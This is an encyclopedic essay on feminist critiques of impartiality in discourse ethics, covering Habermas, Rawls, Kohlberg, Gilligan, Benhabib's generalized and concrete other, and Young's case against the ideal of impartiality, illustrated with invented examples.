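# The generalized and the concrete other: critiques of impartiality in discourse ethics

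## How discourse ethics tests a norm, and whom it imagines

Discourse ethics is the theory that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a free and equal argument. A norm here is a general rule about what people owe one another, such as the rule that one must keep promises. The German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s as a revision of Immanuel Kant's ethics, and most of the later debate concerns Habermas's version. Habermas revised it in essays over more than a decade and never wrote a definitive statement of it.

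In the 1980s and 1990s, the political philosophers Seyla Benhabib and Iris Marion Young objected that moral theories of this kind tend to treat people as interchangeable reasoners. The dispute concerns two ways of seeing another person, either as a generalized other, who has the same rights and rational capacities as oneself, or as a concrete other, a unique individual with a life history, needs and limitations. The objection is harder to apply to discourse ethics, because Habermas required real conversation where Kant had accepted solitary thought. The two sides mainly disagree about whether real conversation is enough to make people consider each other as particular individuals. The same question has recently come up about language models that researchers instruct to answer in place of citizens.

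### The principles D and U

People usually get along by relying on shared expectations. When somebody challenges one of these, the others can force her, bargain with her or give her reasons. Habermas kept the word "discourse" for the third course, an exchange in which people try to convince one another that a disputed claim deserves acceptance. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, set out two principles for discourse about norms:

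- **D**, the discourse principle: a norm can claim validity only if it "could meet with the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse".
- **U**, the principle of universalization: a norm is valid when all concerned could accept, jointly and without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects that its general observance would have for each individual's interests and "value-orientations".

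D defines what would make a norm valid, and U is a rule that people can follow when they argue about a particular norm. In U, "general observance" refers to what happens when everybody follows the norm, not to the results of one act. "Each individual" rules out adding gains and losses together, so a benefit to thousands does not by itself override one person's well-founded refusal. "Value-orientations" are people's convictions about what makes a life good. The 1983 wording mentioned only interests, and Habermas explained that adding value-orientations should keep participants from marginalizing the self-understanding of particular individuals or groups. He also distinguished acceptance from agreement to a contract. A party to a contract signs because the terms suit him, while a participant in discourse has to find the reasons convincing from everyone's point of view.

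He named four conditions that such an argument must meet. Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is left out, everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute, the participants mean what they say, and there is no external or internal coercion, so that only the better reasons lead anyone to say yes or no. An earlier list, which he borrowed from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, also entitles everyone to express attitudes, desires and needs, so the rules formally allow a participant to talk about her needs as well as her principles.

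Habermas thought that anyone who seriously argues already presupposes these conditions, so he did not offer them as his own moral preferences. A speaker who announced "we convinced everybody, once we had sent the objectors out of the room" would have misunderstood what convincing is. From these presuppositions, together with the bare idea of justifying a norm, he hoped to derive U. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* names only one possible exception among his followers and critics to the view that the derivation fails, and Habermas himself came to present U as a hypothesis. This matters because Habermas (1988), in *Morality and Ethical Life*, conceded that the principle's defenders must show that it does not merely reflect "the prejudices of the adult, white, well-educated, western male of today".

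### One norm under test

Suppose a brother holds his sister to the norm that adult children must bring their parents into their own homes once the parents can no longer live alone. The test begins when someone disputes the norm in earnest, because on Habermas's account moral conflicts grow out of everyday life and are not invented by philosophers.

The participants first have to work out whom the norm affects: parents and children, but also spouses, grandchildren who would share a bedroom, and people who nurse the old for a living. They then consider what would follow if everyone observed it, and each says what that would mean for them. A widower says that he would rather live among strangers than have his son wash him. A woman expects that she would have to give up her job to care for her husband's mother. The sister says that her father beat her. None of them can accept the norm as it stands,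 and under U one refusal based on good reasons is enough to defeat it.

The participants may then amend the norm. A second version might require adult children to make sure that a parent gets care, in a form both can live with, but release those whose parents abused them. This version also has consequences, for instance for taxpayers and for old people whose children are released, so the participants go through the same steps again. If nobody affected has a good reason to refuse it, the norm counts as valid, though Habermas regarded every such result as fallible and open to later objection. For applying norms, he adopted a separate principle of appropriateness from the legal theorist Klaus Günther, under which people would decide, for example, whether years of cold neglect amount to abuse.

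If the brother considered the original norm alone in his study, he could want everyone to follow it without contradicting himself, because he owns a large house and is fond of his father. With some effort he might think of the widower's embarrassment, but he would not think of the beatings if his sister had never told anyone about them.

### Kant, Rawls and Mead

The brother's method is more or less Kant's. Kant's categorical imperative is the command to act only on a maxim, a personal rule of action, that one can also will as a universal law. Habermas called this procedure monological, because one person can carry it out in thought, and called his own dialogical, because several people have to carry it out by talking to one another. He thought Kant trusted the lone reasoner because Kant assumed that people live in much the same conditions and want much the same things, so that each can imagine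 everyone else's situation roughly correctly. In a society of many religions and ways of life, people cannot do this, and have to find out from others how a norm looks to them. Thomas McCarthy, an American interpreter whom Habermas quoted with approval, described the change as a move from what each person can will without contradiction to what all can will in agreement.

Habermas brought a similar charge against the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for the basic institutions of their society from an "original position" of equality. The parties to this choice are behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, sex, talents, religion or plan of life, so they cannot tailor the principles to their own advantage. Rawls argued that they would choose equal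 basic liberties first, and would then allow economic inequalities only where these benefit the worst off and everyone has a fair chance at the better positions. Rawls himself noted that, because the veil removes whatever distinguishes the parties, the same arguments convince them all, and one can view their agreement as the choice of a single party picked at random.

That helps explain why Habermas classed Rawls with Kant. Habermas also thought the veil unnecessary, because people who argue under the four conditions are already under pressure to be impartial, and can be impartial while knowing who they are. His criticism is not quite fair to Rawls. Rubio Carracedo, in *«Posición original» y «acción comunicativa»*, finds some accurate points in it, but also exaggerations and inaccuracies. Rawls, replying to Habermas in 1995, insisted that the original position is only a device of argument,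 which citizens at large must discuss and judge. Even so, the parties in the original position have nothing to tell one another. In the example of the ageing parents, Rawls's veil would make the brother fairer to a sister whose situation he knew about, but he would learn nothing new about her from it.

Discourse ethics draws on the American social psychologist George Herbert Mead (1863–1931), who coined the phrase "generalized other". He illustrated it with a ball game. A child playing on a team has to keep in mind what every other player is likely to do and to expect of her, and she learns to see her own move from the position of the team as a whole. The generalized other is this organized attitude of a group or community, as the individual has internalized it. (In the dispute over discourse ethics, the phrase has the narrower sense that Benhabib gave it, of another person regarded as an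 equal bearer of rights.) Mead's method of moral judgment, "ideal role-taking", follows from the same idea, since whoever judges a plan or norm puts herself in the place of each person it would affect. Mead described this as something an individual does privately, but Habermas wanted everyone to do it together and aloud, so that each person can correct what the others imagine about her.

### Can one mind hold the discourse?

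Both principles contain the word "could". A norm is valid if people could agree to it under the four conditions, which no actual meeting completely satisfies. In a meeting that did satisfy them, the participants would have unlimited time, no reason to fear one another, and every relevant consideration before them, and only good reasons would move them. Rank, accent and impatience would no longer affect the result. If a good reason is good for everybody, all the participants should then reach the same verdict, and a single reasoner with the same considerations could have reached it alone. The ideal that Habermas set against Rawls therefore leads back to Rawls's party picked at random.

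The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another way to the same result, starting from the practical problem that no one can assemble everyone a norm affects, some of whom are not yet born. Habermas therefore had to allow "advocatory" discourses, in which those present speak for the absent by imagining their points of view. At the limit, two people argue on behalf of all humanity, present and future. It is hard to see why two people who imagine everyone else should have much more authority than one person who does the same.

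The philosopher Christopher McMahon raised a different objection to the distinction between monological and dialogical. In his weak reading of U, each participant judges separately whether the norm serves everyone's interests, and the judgments happen to coincide. In the strong reading, which he attributed to Habermas, all participants have to form one joint judgment. McMahon thought the strong reading was incoherent, because if nobody can judge before the others have judged, nobody has grounds to begin. It would also mean that a person who breaks a norm withdraws the agreement that made it valid, so others could no longer criticize him for breaking it.

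The second of these arguments is weaker, because people can break a rule without rejecting it in discussion. Habermas said that moral insight supplies only a weak motive and that people with a bad conscience act against norms they accept as justified. The first argument fails if participants can form provisional judgments and revise them as they listen, as people do in most discussions.

How much of the problem remains depends on why Habermas wanted other people present. One reason is that they know things. The sister knows about the beatings, and the brother's verdict is unreliable until he has heard her, though a sufficiently well-informed observer would not need to ask. Habermas's other reason applies however much the observer knows. He held that agreement about a fact merely indicates that the statement is true, whereas agreement about a norm helps to make the norm valid, and that each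 individual's "yes" or "no" is "nonsubstitutable". On that view, someone who correctly predicts the sister's answer has still not obtained it. But advocates do answer for the absent and the unborn, and Habermas could not forbid this. He had good grounds to require that people who can speak for themselves do so. For those who cannot, his theory relies on imagined others, as its rivals do.

### Kohlberg's stages and Gilligan's objection

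Habermas drew on psychological research into how people reason about others in moral conflicts to support his account of the moral point of view. In the 1950s, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began presenting boys with short moral dilemmas. In the best known, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price, and the druggist will neither sell it for less nor let him pay later. Should Heinz steal the drug? Kohlberg scored the boys' reasons, not whether they answered yes or no. He sorted the reasons into six stages and held that people pass through these in a fixed order, though most stop before the last.

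| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | A typical reason about Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Obedience, and escaping punishment | He will go to prison if he steals |
| | 2 | Serving one's own needs, trading favours | He needs his wife, and she would do it for him |
| Conventional | 3 | Being a good person in the eyes of those close by | A good husband would do it |
| | 4 | Upholding law and social order | Nobody is safe if desperate people ignore the law |
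| Postconventional | 5 | Respecting rights and rules that free people would agree on | The right to life comes before the right to property |
| | 6 | Following principles acceptable from every position | The druggist would agree if he imagined himself as the patient |

Kohlberg's sixth stage requires moral judgments to be reversible, meaning that they remain acceptable when one takes the place of each person involved. The druggist must give up his claim when he imagines himself as the dying woman, but she can keep hers when she imagines herself as the druggist. Kohlberg saw that this idea resembled Mead's and Rawls's. He found so few subjects at this stage that he eventually dropped it from his scoring manual and kept it as a theoretical end point. Habermas objected that reversibility in this form is still an exercise one person carries out alone.

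Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, raised another objection in *In a Different Voice* (1982). She compared two bright eleven-year-olds, whom she called Jake and Amy. Jake was sure that Heinz should steal the drug, since a life is worth more than money. He compared the dilemma to a mathematics problem with humans in it. Amy thought that Heinz should not steal the drug, but that his wife should not die either. She suggested that he might borrow the money. If he stole the drug, she reasoned, he might go to prison, and his wife would have no one to look after her if she fell ill again. She thought the couple should talk it over and make the druggist understand. On Kohlberg's scale, Jake's answers fell between stages 3 and 4, and Amy's about a full stage lower.

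Gilligan thought Amy had answered a different question. Jake assumed that Heinz must either steal or not, and weighed life against property. Amy asked what Heinz could do other than steal, and she saw three people whose relations would continue after the theft. Gilligan called Amy's way of thinking an ethic of care and Jake's an ethic of justice. She argued that a scale with impartial principles at the top would mistake care for an immature form of justice, and pointed out that Kohlberg had built the scale from interviews with boys only.

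Many readers thought Gilligan was saying that women and men reason differently about morality, but the evidence for that is weak. Lawrence Walker reviewed the research on Kohlberg's scale in 1984 and found that the sexes seldom differed in their scores. Sara Jaffee and Janet Shibley Hyde pooled more than a hundred studies in 2000 and found that women leaned towards care by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation and men towards justice by about a fifth. Differences that small mean the two groups overlap almost entirely. Gilligan herself had written that theme, not gender, characterizes the different voice, although her choice of examples encouraged the other reading.

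This result does not answer the philosophical objection. Even if as many boys as girls answered like Amy, it would still be an open question whether her attention to these three people and their future is a less developed kind of moral thinking. Benhabib took up the question in this form. Feminist critics of the period also charged that the supposedly neutral reasoner of Kantian theory is a man in disguise. That charge concerns whose lives the theorists had in mind when they described a reasoner without ties, so the test scores of boys and girls have little bearing on it either.

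Habermas's discourse ethics requires the people concerned to talk, as Amy wants them to, while Jake solves the problem in his head. But Amy wants the talk to make this druggist see what is happening to this woman, and she believes that he will then give way. U does not provide for that. Participants who apply it look for a rule about property and rescue that would hold for every druggist and every patient.

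## Benhabib's argument for the concrete other

Amy hopes that talking to the druggist will change his mind, but Kohlberg's story gives her only his price and his refusal. Kohlberg did not say whether the druggist has debts, a sick wife of his own or an old quarrel with Heinz. Benhabib thought this omission was typical of a whole family of moral theories. In her 1985 essay *The Generalized and the Concrete Other*, she used the dispute between Kohlberg and Gilligan to ask whether feminists had anything to contribute to moral philosophy itself. She wrote a further version in 1987 and revised the essay again for *Situating the Self* (Benhabib, 1992). In her introduction to that book, she expected less agreement from moral conversation than she had in 1987.

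Benhabib's criticism of Kohlberg and Rawls is internal, because she shared their aim of making moral judgments that take account of every person's point of view. She argued that nobody can make such a judgment while knowing as little about people as the two men thought sufficient.

### Men like mushrooms

In 1984 Kohlberg answered Gilligan by granting that care and responsibility widen the moral domain, but he assigned them mainly to relations with family, friends and members of one's own group. He described problems of marriage and divorce as usually personal, outside morality in his formal sense. Benhabib, in *Az általánosított és a konkrét másik*, a Hungarian translation of the 1987 version, traced this line between the moral and the personal back to the social contract theorists. Ancient and medieval writers had derived the rules of justice from a larger account of the good life. When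 early modern philosophers abandoned this account, they made justice a matter of what independent men could rationally agree on, and left each man to decide for himself how to live. This protected freedom of religion and thought, but it also made the household private. Heads of households dealt with each other under rules of justice, while the work that fell to women, bearing children and looking after people, was treated as a part of nature that needed no justification.

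Benhabib took an image from Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to think of men as having just sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no obligations to one another. She pointed out that such men have no mothers and were never children. She thought of Rawls's parties behind the veil of ignorance as similar to Hobbes's men, because they also have no prior moral ties to one another.

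Benhabib called the theories in this tradition, from Hobbes to Rawls, substitutionalist. In her view, they are meant to apply to all human beings but take one group's experience as the standard human case, so members of that group implicitly stand in for everyone else. She wrote that these are white male adults who own property or at least have a profession.

This historical account is a quick reading of a few famous books. Even if it is right, it does not show that the theories are false, since a principle thought up by a man who owned property may still be fair to his wife. Benhabib needed an argument that did not depend on who had invented the theories, so she distinguished two ways of regarding another person.

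### The two standpoints

Someone who takes the standpoint of the generalized other regards each person as a rational being with the same rights and duties she would claim for herself. She knows that the other has needs and feelings, but she bases his moral dignity on what all speaking and acting beings have in common. Someone who takes the standpoint of the concrete other regards each person as an individual with a particular history, identity and emotional make-up. She leaves aside what they share and tries to understand what he needs, what moves him and what he hopes for.

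Benhabib attached a different set of norms and feelings to each standpoint:

| | Generalized other | Concrete other |
|---|---|---|
| Governing norm | Formal equality and reciprocity: each may expect from others what they may expect from her | Equity and complementary reciprocity: each may expect treatment that recognizes her particular needs, talents and capacities |
| Usual setting | Public and institutional | Private and non-institutional |
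| Moral categories | Right, obligation, entitlement | Responsibility, bonding, sharing |
| Moral feelings | Respect, duty, worthiness, dignity | Love, care, sympathy, solidarity |
| What one affirms in the other | His humanity | His individuality |

In formal reciprocity, each person owes the other the same thing. If one has a right to something, the other has a duty not to hinder her, and vice versa. In complementary reciprocity, the two may give each other quite different things. For example, one friend may listen to the other's problems while the other lends her van, and neither keeps track of who has given more. In relationships of friendship, love and care, people are also expected to do more for each other than their rights require.

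Benhabib wanted to question the division shown in the table. She said that her distinction was critical and did not prescribe a moral theory to match the right-hand column. Modern societies assigned rights to public life and tenderness to the home, and philosophers then treated the two standpoints as incompatible. She also doubted that the activities in the right-hand column belong by nature to women, since everyone is a concrete other to somebody.

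### The argument from reversibility

Kohlberg compared ideal role-taking to musical chairs, in which the person judging sits in everybody's chair in turn, and he thought that Rawls's veil of ignorance models this perfectly. Benhabib argued that the veil makes such role-taking impossible.

1. A moral judgment must be reversible, so the person judging must be able to take the place of everyone involved.
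2. She can take another person's place only if she can tell that person from herself.
3. What distinguishes one person from another is the life each has led, with its attachments, needs and aims. The bare capacity to choose does not distinguish them, because they all have it.
4. Behind the veil of ignorance the parties know none of these particulars, about themselves or about one another.
5. Behind the veil, therefore, nothing distinguishes the other from oneself, and there is no other whose place one could take.
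6. A moral judgment must also be universalizable, so the person judging must treat like situations alike.
7. What kind of situation people are in depends partly on who they are and what has passed between them.
8. Someone who knows nothing about the people therefore cannot tell which situations are alike.
9. A theory that admits only the generalized other fails its own tests of reversibility and universalizability.

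Much of the argument depends on the third premise, which Benhabib took partly from the political philosopher Michael Sandel, who had criticized Rawls for describing a self that exists before it has any aims. Kant had faced the same difficulty, because if memory, body and family belong only to the world of appearances, the self that remains is the same in everybody. Benhabib wrote that nobody could tell whether such a being was a human self, an angel or the Holy Spirit. On her account, a human self is the protagonist of a life story. People are born into a family, a language and a sex that they did not choose, and they become particular individuals by making a coherent story out of these circumstances and their own actions. She therefore called the agreement behind Rawls's veil "definitional identity", meaning that the parties agree because Rawls had defined them as one person.

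The step from the fourth premise to the fifth is open to challenge. Rawls's parties do not know who they are, but the citizen who carries out the thought experiment knows that she is considering the prospects of sick people, poor people and believers in unpopular religions. Susan Moller Okin later defended Rawls along these lines. The second half of the argument does not depend on that step, because it applies to anyone who judges from a description that leaves out the people involved, whether or not she pretends not to know who she is.

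Benhabib herself raised an objection to her case against Kohlberg, that his subjects were not behind a veil of ignorance. She answered that the wording of his dilemmas has the same effect, because Kohlberg had already decided that the druggist's motives and the couple's history did not count. She cited Gilligan's interviews with women who were considering an abortion. Several of them expressed views about the nature of morality that belonged at Kohlberg's highest level, yet none of them scored as principled when they judged his invented cases. They objected to the violence in the dilemma itself, which they thought compromised the justice of any solution.

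The argument is also stronger against Kohlberg than against Rawls. Rawls has people choose principles for basic institutions without knowing anyone's particular character, and this ignorance does less harm there than in Kohlberg's work, which used the same device as a model for judging what one person should do to another.

### A quarrel between friends

Benhabib's own examples are small. In one, a person sees a lack of generosity where another sees his right to do nothing. In another, one person complains that the other is jealous, and she says she only wanted more attention. A listener also has to know the speaker to tell whether a remark was a betrayal of confidence or a harmless slip of the tongue.

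In an invented dispute of the same kind, Ruth asks her friend Daniel to look after her son on Saturday so that she can work an extra shift. Daniel has no plans but says no. When he notices that she is angry, he asks himself whether he could accept the refusal in her place. He imagines asking a friend for a favour, being refused, and ringing somebody else. He concludes that people may decide for themselves how to spend a free Saturday, and he would gladly grant everyone, including Ruth, the same liberty.

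Ruth also imagines herself in his place. With an empty day ahead of her, she would have said yes immediately, so she concludes that he does not much care about her.

Daniel and Ruth have each imagined being in the other's position, but with their own character. Daniel does not know that Ruth has nobody else to ask, or how much she dislikes asking, and he has half forgotten that she had his daughters to stay for most of a summer when his marriage broke up. Ruth does not know that Daniel brought up three younger brothers, that he agreed to nearly everything people asked of him until he was forty, and that he is now trying to keep one day a week for himself.

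Universalizing their rules does not settle the disagreement between Daniel and Ruth. Daniel's rule is that friends may decline an inconvenient favour. Ruth's is that someone who took help in a crisis should return it when he can. Each could want everyone to follow both rules, and they would probably agree if they discussed the rules in general. They disagree about which rule applies this Saturday. Daniel's refusal resembles both other refusals of small favours and other cases of forgetting a debt. To decide which resemblance matters, they need the facts about each other that they lack.

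If Daniel and Ruth regarded each other only as generalized others, they would miss the substance of their quarrel. They would still recognize that Daniel has a right to his Saturday and that nothing Ruth could tell him would entitle her to take it by force.

### Why the knowledge has to come from conversation

So far the argument shows that a moral judge needs to know about people, but not that she must talk to them. A novelist who had invented Ruth and Daniel would know everything relevant about both and could compare their situations without asking them anything. Real people have to rely on one another for much of this knowledge, and Benhabib, like Habermas, rejected the picture of moral agents as geometers who sit in separate rooms and arrive at the same solution. Her further reason for insisting on actual dialogue concerns the nature of needs.

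Benhabib read Rawls and Kohlberg as treating needs and desires as private facts, which people bring ready-made to the discussion and base their claims on without anyone asking where they came from. Benhabib held that people interpret their needs, and that these interpretations have a history and can change. They reflect early childhood, fantasies and disappointments as well as a person's conscious aims. In her 1992 account, a person's identity combines what they have done and intend to do with what others expect of them and how others interpret their actions.

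Ruth may therefore discover while explaining herself that she minded having to ask more than she minded the shift. Daniel may notice that what he has been calling a need for rest is partly a habit of hearing every request as an order. An observer could not have known these things beforehand, because Ruth and Daniel had not yet understood themselves this way. So conversation can change what participants think they need, as well as gather information and establish whether each person agrees.

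Such changes are not always for the better. Ruth is the one who depends on favours, and Daniel might talk her into believing that she needs less than she does. Ruth can object to that too, because Benhabib lets participants question the rules of the conversation while they talk, including who speaks most and who gets to describe the problem. In Rawls's original position, the parties must accept the rules before they choose any principles. Benhabib's participants may also use everything they know, since she thinks more knowledge makes a decision more rational. They can discuss what they want and whether it is worth wanting, and are not limited to what Rawls called primary goods, such as rights and income, which he supposed people want whatever else they want. By these standards, Amy was not being immature when she declined to choose between theft and a death, because she was disputing how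 the situation had been defined.

Benhabib also had a political reason for bringing needs into the discussion. If a society treats needs and feelings as private, it also shields from debate the arrangements under which women meet those needs. A wife who complained of her husband's violence could be told that it was a family matter. Critics had accused the women's movement of authoritarian leanings on the ground that opening such matters to debate would leave nothing private. Benhabib replied that making a matter public can mean opening it to reflection and criticism or subjecting it to law, and that the first does not commit anyone to the second. Feminists who criticize pornography as degrading, for example, would need separate legal and constitutional arguments for banning it.

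The reply deals well enough with intrusion by the state. It is less helpful to Daniel if he does not want to discuss his childhood with Ruth, because a friend can be intrusive without legal authority.

### Universalism without stand-ins

In the 1987 version of her essay, Benhabib concluded that respect for the generalized other is necessary but not sufficient for a moral point of view. She asked whether a theory confined to concrete others would not be racist, sexist and relativist, since race, sex, class and culture are among the things that distinguish concrete people. She also accepted that any theory of justice for a complex modern society needs rights. This contradicts readers who took the essay's emphasis on particular people as a rejection of general standards. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, for example, understood Benhabib to say that moral theory must abandon the generalized other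 in favour of the concrete other.

Benhabib called her own position interactive universalism. Like the older universalists, she believed that people can settle disputes about norms by reasoning, and that fairness and reciprocity belong to any moral standpoint. But while substitutionalists first describe the human being and then ask what such a being would accept, she started with people who differ, and held that they still have to work out a standpoint acceptable to all of them, often through political struggle. Interactive universalism does not require approving of every difference. For example, the members of a family that sends only its sons to school should be heard, but the daughters may then ask for reasons for the practice.

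Benhabib's argument depends on the premise that everyone deserves a hearing. She derived it, as Habermas did, from what people presuppose when they argue, and she defended it with a dilemma. Suppose someone claims to have good reasons for treating a group as inferior. If the reasons are good, he should be able to win the assent of its members. If he seeks their assent, he admits them to the conversation, where they may say no. If he does not, he denies them any chance to reject his view, and the view is unjust. The sociologist Owen Abbott (2023), in *Interactive Universalism, the Concrete Other, and Discourse Ethics*, replied that this greatly overstates the role of argument in prejudice. Many racists do not care whether they convince anybody, and many people act on racist attitudes that they would never state as a position.

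Abbott is right about racists who do not care about justification, but their indifference does not answer Benhabib's question, which was whether anyone could justify inequality. A different weakness of the dilemma is that a racist may offer his reasons only to the people he considers his equals. Calling this unjust assumes that the others count morally, which the argument was supposed to establish. Benhabib did not claim that this belief comes automatically with the ability to speak, since she thought that modern ethical theories differ from older ones precisely in extending the moral community to all human beings. In a 1994 reply to her critics, she observed that the minimal content of universal respect had become easier to defend than the possibility of justifying it rationally.

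### Justice and the rest of morality

By 1992 Benhabib described the two standpoints as the ends of a continuum. At one end is respect for every human being, which democracies institutionalize as civil, legal and political rights. At the other is the care that people owe to those closest to them. Parents, spouses and siblings already know how to reason from the standpoint of the concrete other, because their roles require it. She placed civic friendship and solidarity in between. Through them, citizens who are not close to one another learn to understand each other's situations.

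The continuum shows that Benhabib did not want to choose between the standpoints. But people's places on it depend on how close they are to us, and her argument does not rely on closeness. A judge about to sentence a stranger may need to know his life story, and a mother who reads her daughter's diary violates the rights of someone very close to her. Benhabib also wrote that every generalized other is a concrete other too. This fits her argument better because it applies both standpoints to every person, near or far.

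She drew two conclusions about the scope of morality. The first is that morality includes more than justice. Kohlberg regarded most obligations of care as personal matters, and Habermas separated questions of justice, which concern norms valid for everyone, from questions of the good life. On this division, little in Ruth and Daniel's quarrel is of moral interest once Ruth concedes that he was within his rights. For Benhabib, whether he has been a good friend is also a moral question. She placed obligations of care at the centre of morality, though she still gave justice a privileged position there. Similarly, participants who apply U to the norm about ageing parents can decide whether children must ensure that a parent gets care. But how a son can wash his father without humiliating him is also a moral problem, and a general norm will not solve it.

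Her second conclusion is that justice applies inside the home. The norms of freedom and equality, she wrote, had "stopped at the household door", and the division of labour between husbands and wives had escaped moral and political examination. The two conclusions correct each other, because philosophers who only raised the standing of care might praise women for work they had never agreed to do alone.

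Abbott, following the political theorist Kimberly Hutchings, objects that the generalized other still takes priority, because Benhabib counts moral judgments as good only if they respect everyone equally. Abbott is right about the priority, but it seems defensible. Knowing the concrete person affects how people understand a situation and what they owe each other in it, while equal respect limits what they may do about it. Once Daniel has told his friend Ruth about his brothers, she knows exactly how to make him feel guilty, and his right to refuse protects him if she tries.

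### Understanding instead of unanimity

*Benhabib and a Public Space for Concrete Selves* (2017) lists three faults that Benhabib found in modern moral and political theory and still saw in Habermas: the primacy of law, excessive rationalism, and blindness to gender. She had also taken much from him, including the idea that people can discuss their needs. In the 1970s Habermas had proposed going beyond Kohlberg's six stages to an ethics in which people would discuss their needs, and Kohlberg accepted the extension. But Benhabib thought that Habermas then brought in the concrete other "by the back door", as part of a mature individual's relation to his own inner nature, and left out real other people. He also assigned questions of the good life to the sphere of aesthetic expression, where feminist complaints about intimate relations would again count as private. When he later added value-orientations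 to U, his position moved closer to hers, but he still separated justice from the good life.

Benhabib and Habermas also differed about where discourse should lead. In 1987 Benhabib still wrote that participants should accept only what everyone could agree was in the best interest of each. Five years later she called the consensus of all "a counterfactual illusion". She now held that people show their moral seriousness by being willing to reason from the other's point of view and by continuing to seek an understanding in a conversation without a fixed end. She used Hannah Arendt's phrase "enlarged thinking" for the ability to reason this way. Habermas had wanted participants to discover the general interest, but Benhabib came to see it as an ideal that guides a discussion and that nobody should expect the discussion to reach.

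Benhabib also dropped U. In a passage Abbott quotes, she said that D is enough as the only test of universalizability, provided that participants respect one another and have equal standing in the conversation.

These two changes are hard to reconcile. D still makes the validity of a norm depend on the approval of everyone concerned. If such approval is an illusion, no one could ever say that a norm has passed. Benhabib could answer that D explains what people claim when they call a norm valid, and that they can examine that claim only through the conversation. This answer is consistent, but it makes the effect of a single refusal less clear. A well-founded refusal defeats a norm under U, but in a conversation that aims at understanding it may only be a reason to keep talking.

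Between friends this is often enough. Daniel may keep his Saturday, and Ruth may stop thinking that he does not care about her, even if they never agree who was right. Legislators, however, eventually have to vote. For politics, Benhabib therefore put less weight on finding a common interest than on reaching decisions through procedures that are open and fair to all. She added that these procedures must not exclude people whose interests cannot yet be expressed in the accepted language of public debate. Such people may first have to argue that a grievance others regard as a private misfortune belongs on the agenda.

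## Young's case against the ideal of impartiality

Benhabib wanted people to bring new grievances into public debate, but she still considered respect for the generalized other a necessary part of morality. Iris Marion Young proposed giving up the moral ideal of impartiality, which is to judge from a standpoint that favours no one's particular position, interests or feelings. In *Impartiality and the Civic Public* (1985), she urged movements for emancipation to break with modern political ideals instead of trying to recover their suppressed possibilities. She reworked the essay as the fourth chapter of *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990).

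In *O ideal da imparcialidade e o público cívico* (2012), the Portuguese translation of that chapter, Young began with feminist critics who accepted impartial reasoning in courts, public offices and markets, and asked for a different ethics only at home and among friends. She thought that they had left the division between public reason and private feeling in place, and that impartiality is the wrong ideal for courts and public offices too.

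Suppose the manager of a care home wants a fair rule about lateness. She decides that any cook, nurse or care assistant who arrives late three times in three months will get a written warning. She has no favourites, and she sets aside her irritation with one assistant. She drives to work, but the assistants' day shift begins at six and the first bus doesn't reach the home until ten past.

### The logic of identity

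Young traced such mistakes to a habit of thought that she called the logic of identity, following the German philosopher Theodor Adorno. Adorno had argued that no concept captures everything about the thing it is applied to. Young granted that all thinking involves ordering and comparing. People follow the logic of identity when they go further and try to bring different things under one category, and all the categories under one principle, so that nothing remains outside it.

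Things we experience are more or less alike in many respects at once. Two assistants who both arrive at ten past six are equally late, but one overslept and the other waited for the bus. A manager who treats their cases as the same has to disregard these reasons. Young thought that people then treat whatever they disregard as the inferior half of a pair, such as normal and deviant, essence and accident, or reason and feeling. A thinker who tries to unify things therefore divides them instead, and comes to regard what was merely different as wholly other.

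This is a very sweeping diagnosis of Western philosophy to make in a few pages. It also cannot show by itself what is wrong with a particular rule, because every rule leaves something out. The lateness rule also leaves out the colour of the assistants' hair, and that is not a fault. Young had to show that people who aim at impartiality leave out things that matter to a moral judgment.

### Three ways of denying difference

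Young described the impartial reasoner as detached, dispassionate and universal, and argued that in each of these respects the reasoner denies a difference between people or cases.

Young's impartial reasoner is detached because he abstracts from the particular situation. He wants the same rules to cover every case, and the fewer rules he needs, the surer he feels that he is impartial. The care home manager needs only one rule, which treats sleeping through an alarm and waiting for a bus that never came as the same offence.

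To be dispassionate, the impartial reasoner has to keep feelings out of his reasoning. Philosophers in this tradition think of reason as the same in everyone, whereas needs, attachments and desires differ from person to person. Young objected that they therefore treat all feelings as equally irrational and irrelevant. The manager was right to distrust her irritation, but if she distrusts her sympathy for a tired employee just as much, she disregards a feeling that might have led her to ask about the bus.

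Young objected most to the way impartiality reduces many moral subjects to one. An impartial reasoner believes he has already counted everyone's interests, so he has no need to consult anyone. Rawls is an awkward target for this charge because he had accused the utilitarians of the same fault. They imagined an impartial spectator who combines everyone's desires into one system, as if they belonged to a single person. Rawls wanted the parties themselves to choose. But he also made them mutually disinterested, so that hearing what another party wants cannot influence them, and he suggested that a messenger might carry proposals between them and announce when they had agreed. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall went further with a thicker veil of ignorance, behind which people are also unmoved by any preference that not all rational agents share. He acknowledged that this leaves only one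 chooser.

### Why Young thought the ideal impossible

Young denied that impartiality is useful even as an ideal that nobody reaches, because she thought that people who move towards it lose what they need in order to judge. On her account, it therefore differs from the ideal of a perfect performance, which helps a pianist improve even if she never achieves it.

Young argued that every point of view belongs to somebody with a history and a place in society, so nobody with a point of view can stand apart from all of them. Someone without a point of view would not understand a moral problem, because its substance always comes from a particular social setting, and would have no reason to solve it. Young cited the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that practical deliberation, unlike scientific inquiry, is always in the first person, since the person who deliberates will be the one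 who acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes her conclusion: "The ideal of impartiality is an idealist fiction."

Young also found support in Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher who valued objectivity but saw a limit to it. Being objective means setting aside how things look from particular positions. But how things look to people is part of reality, so an objective description of reality is incomplete.

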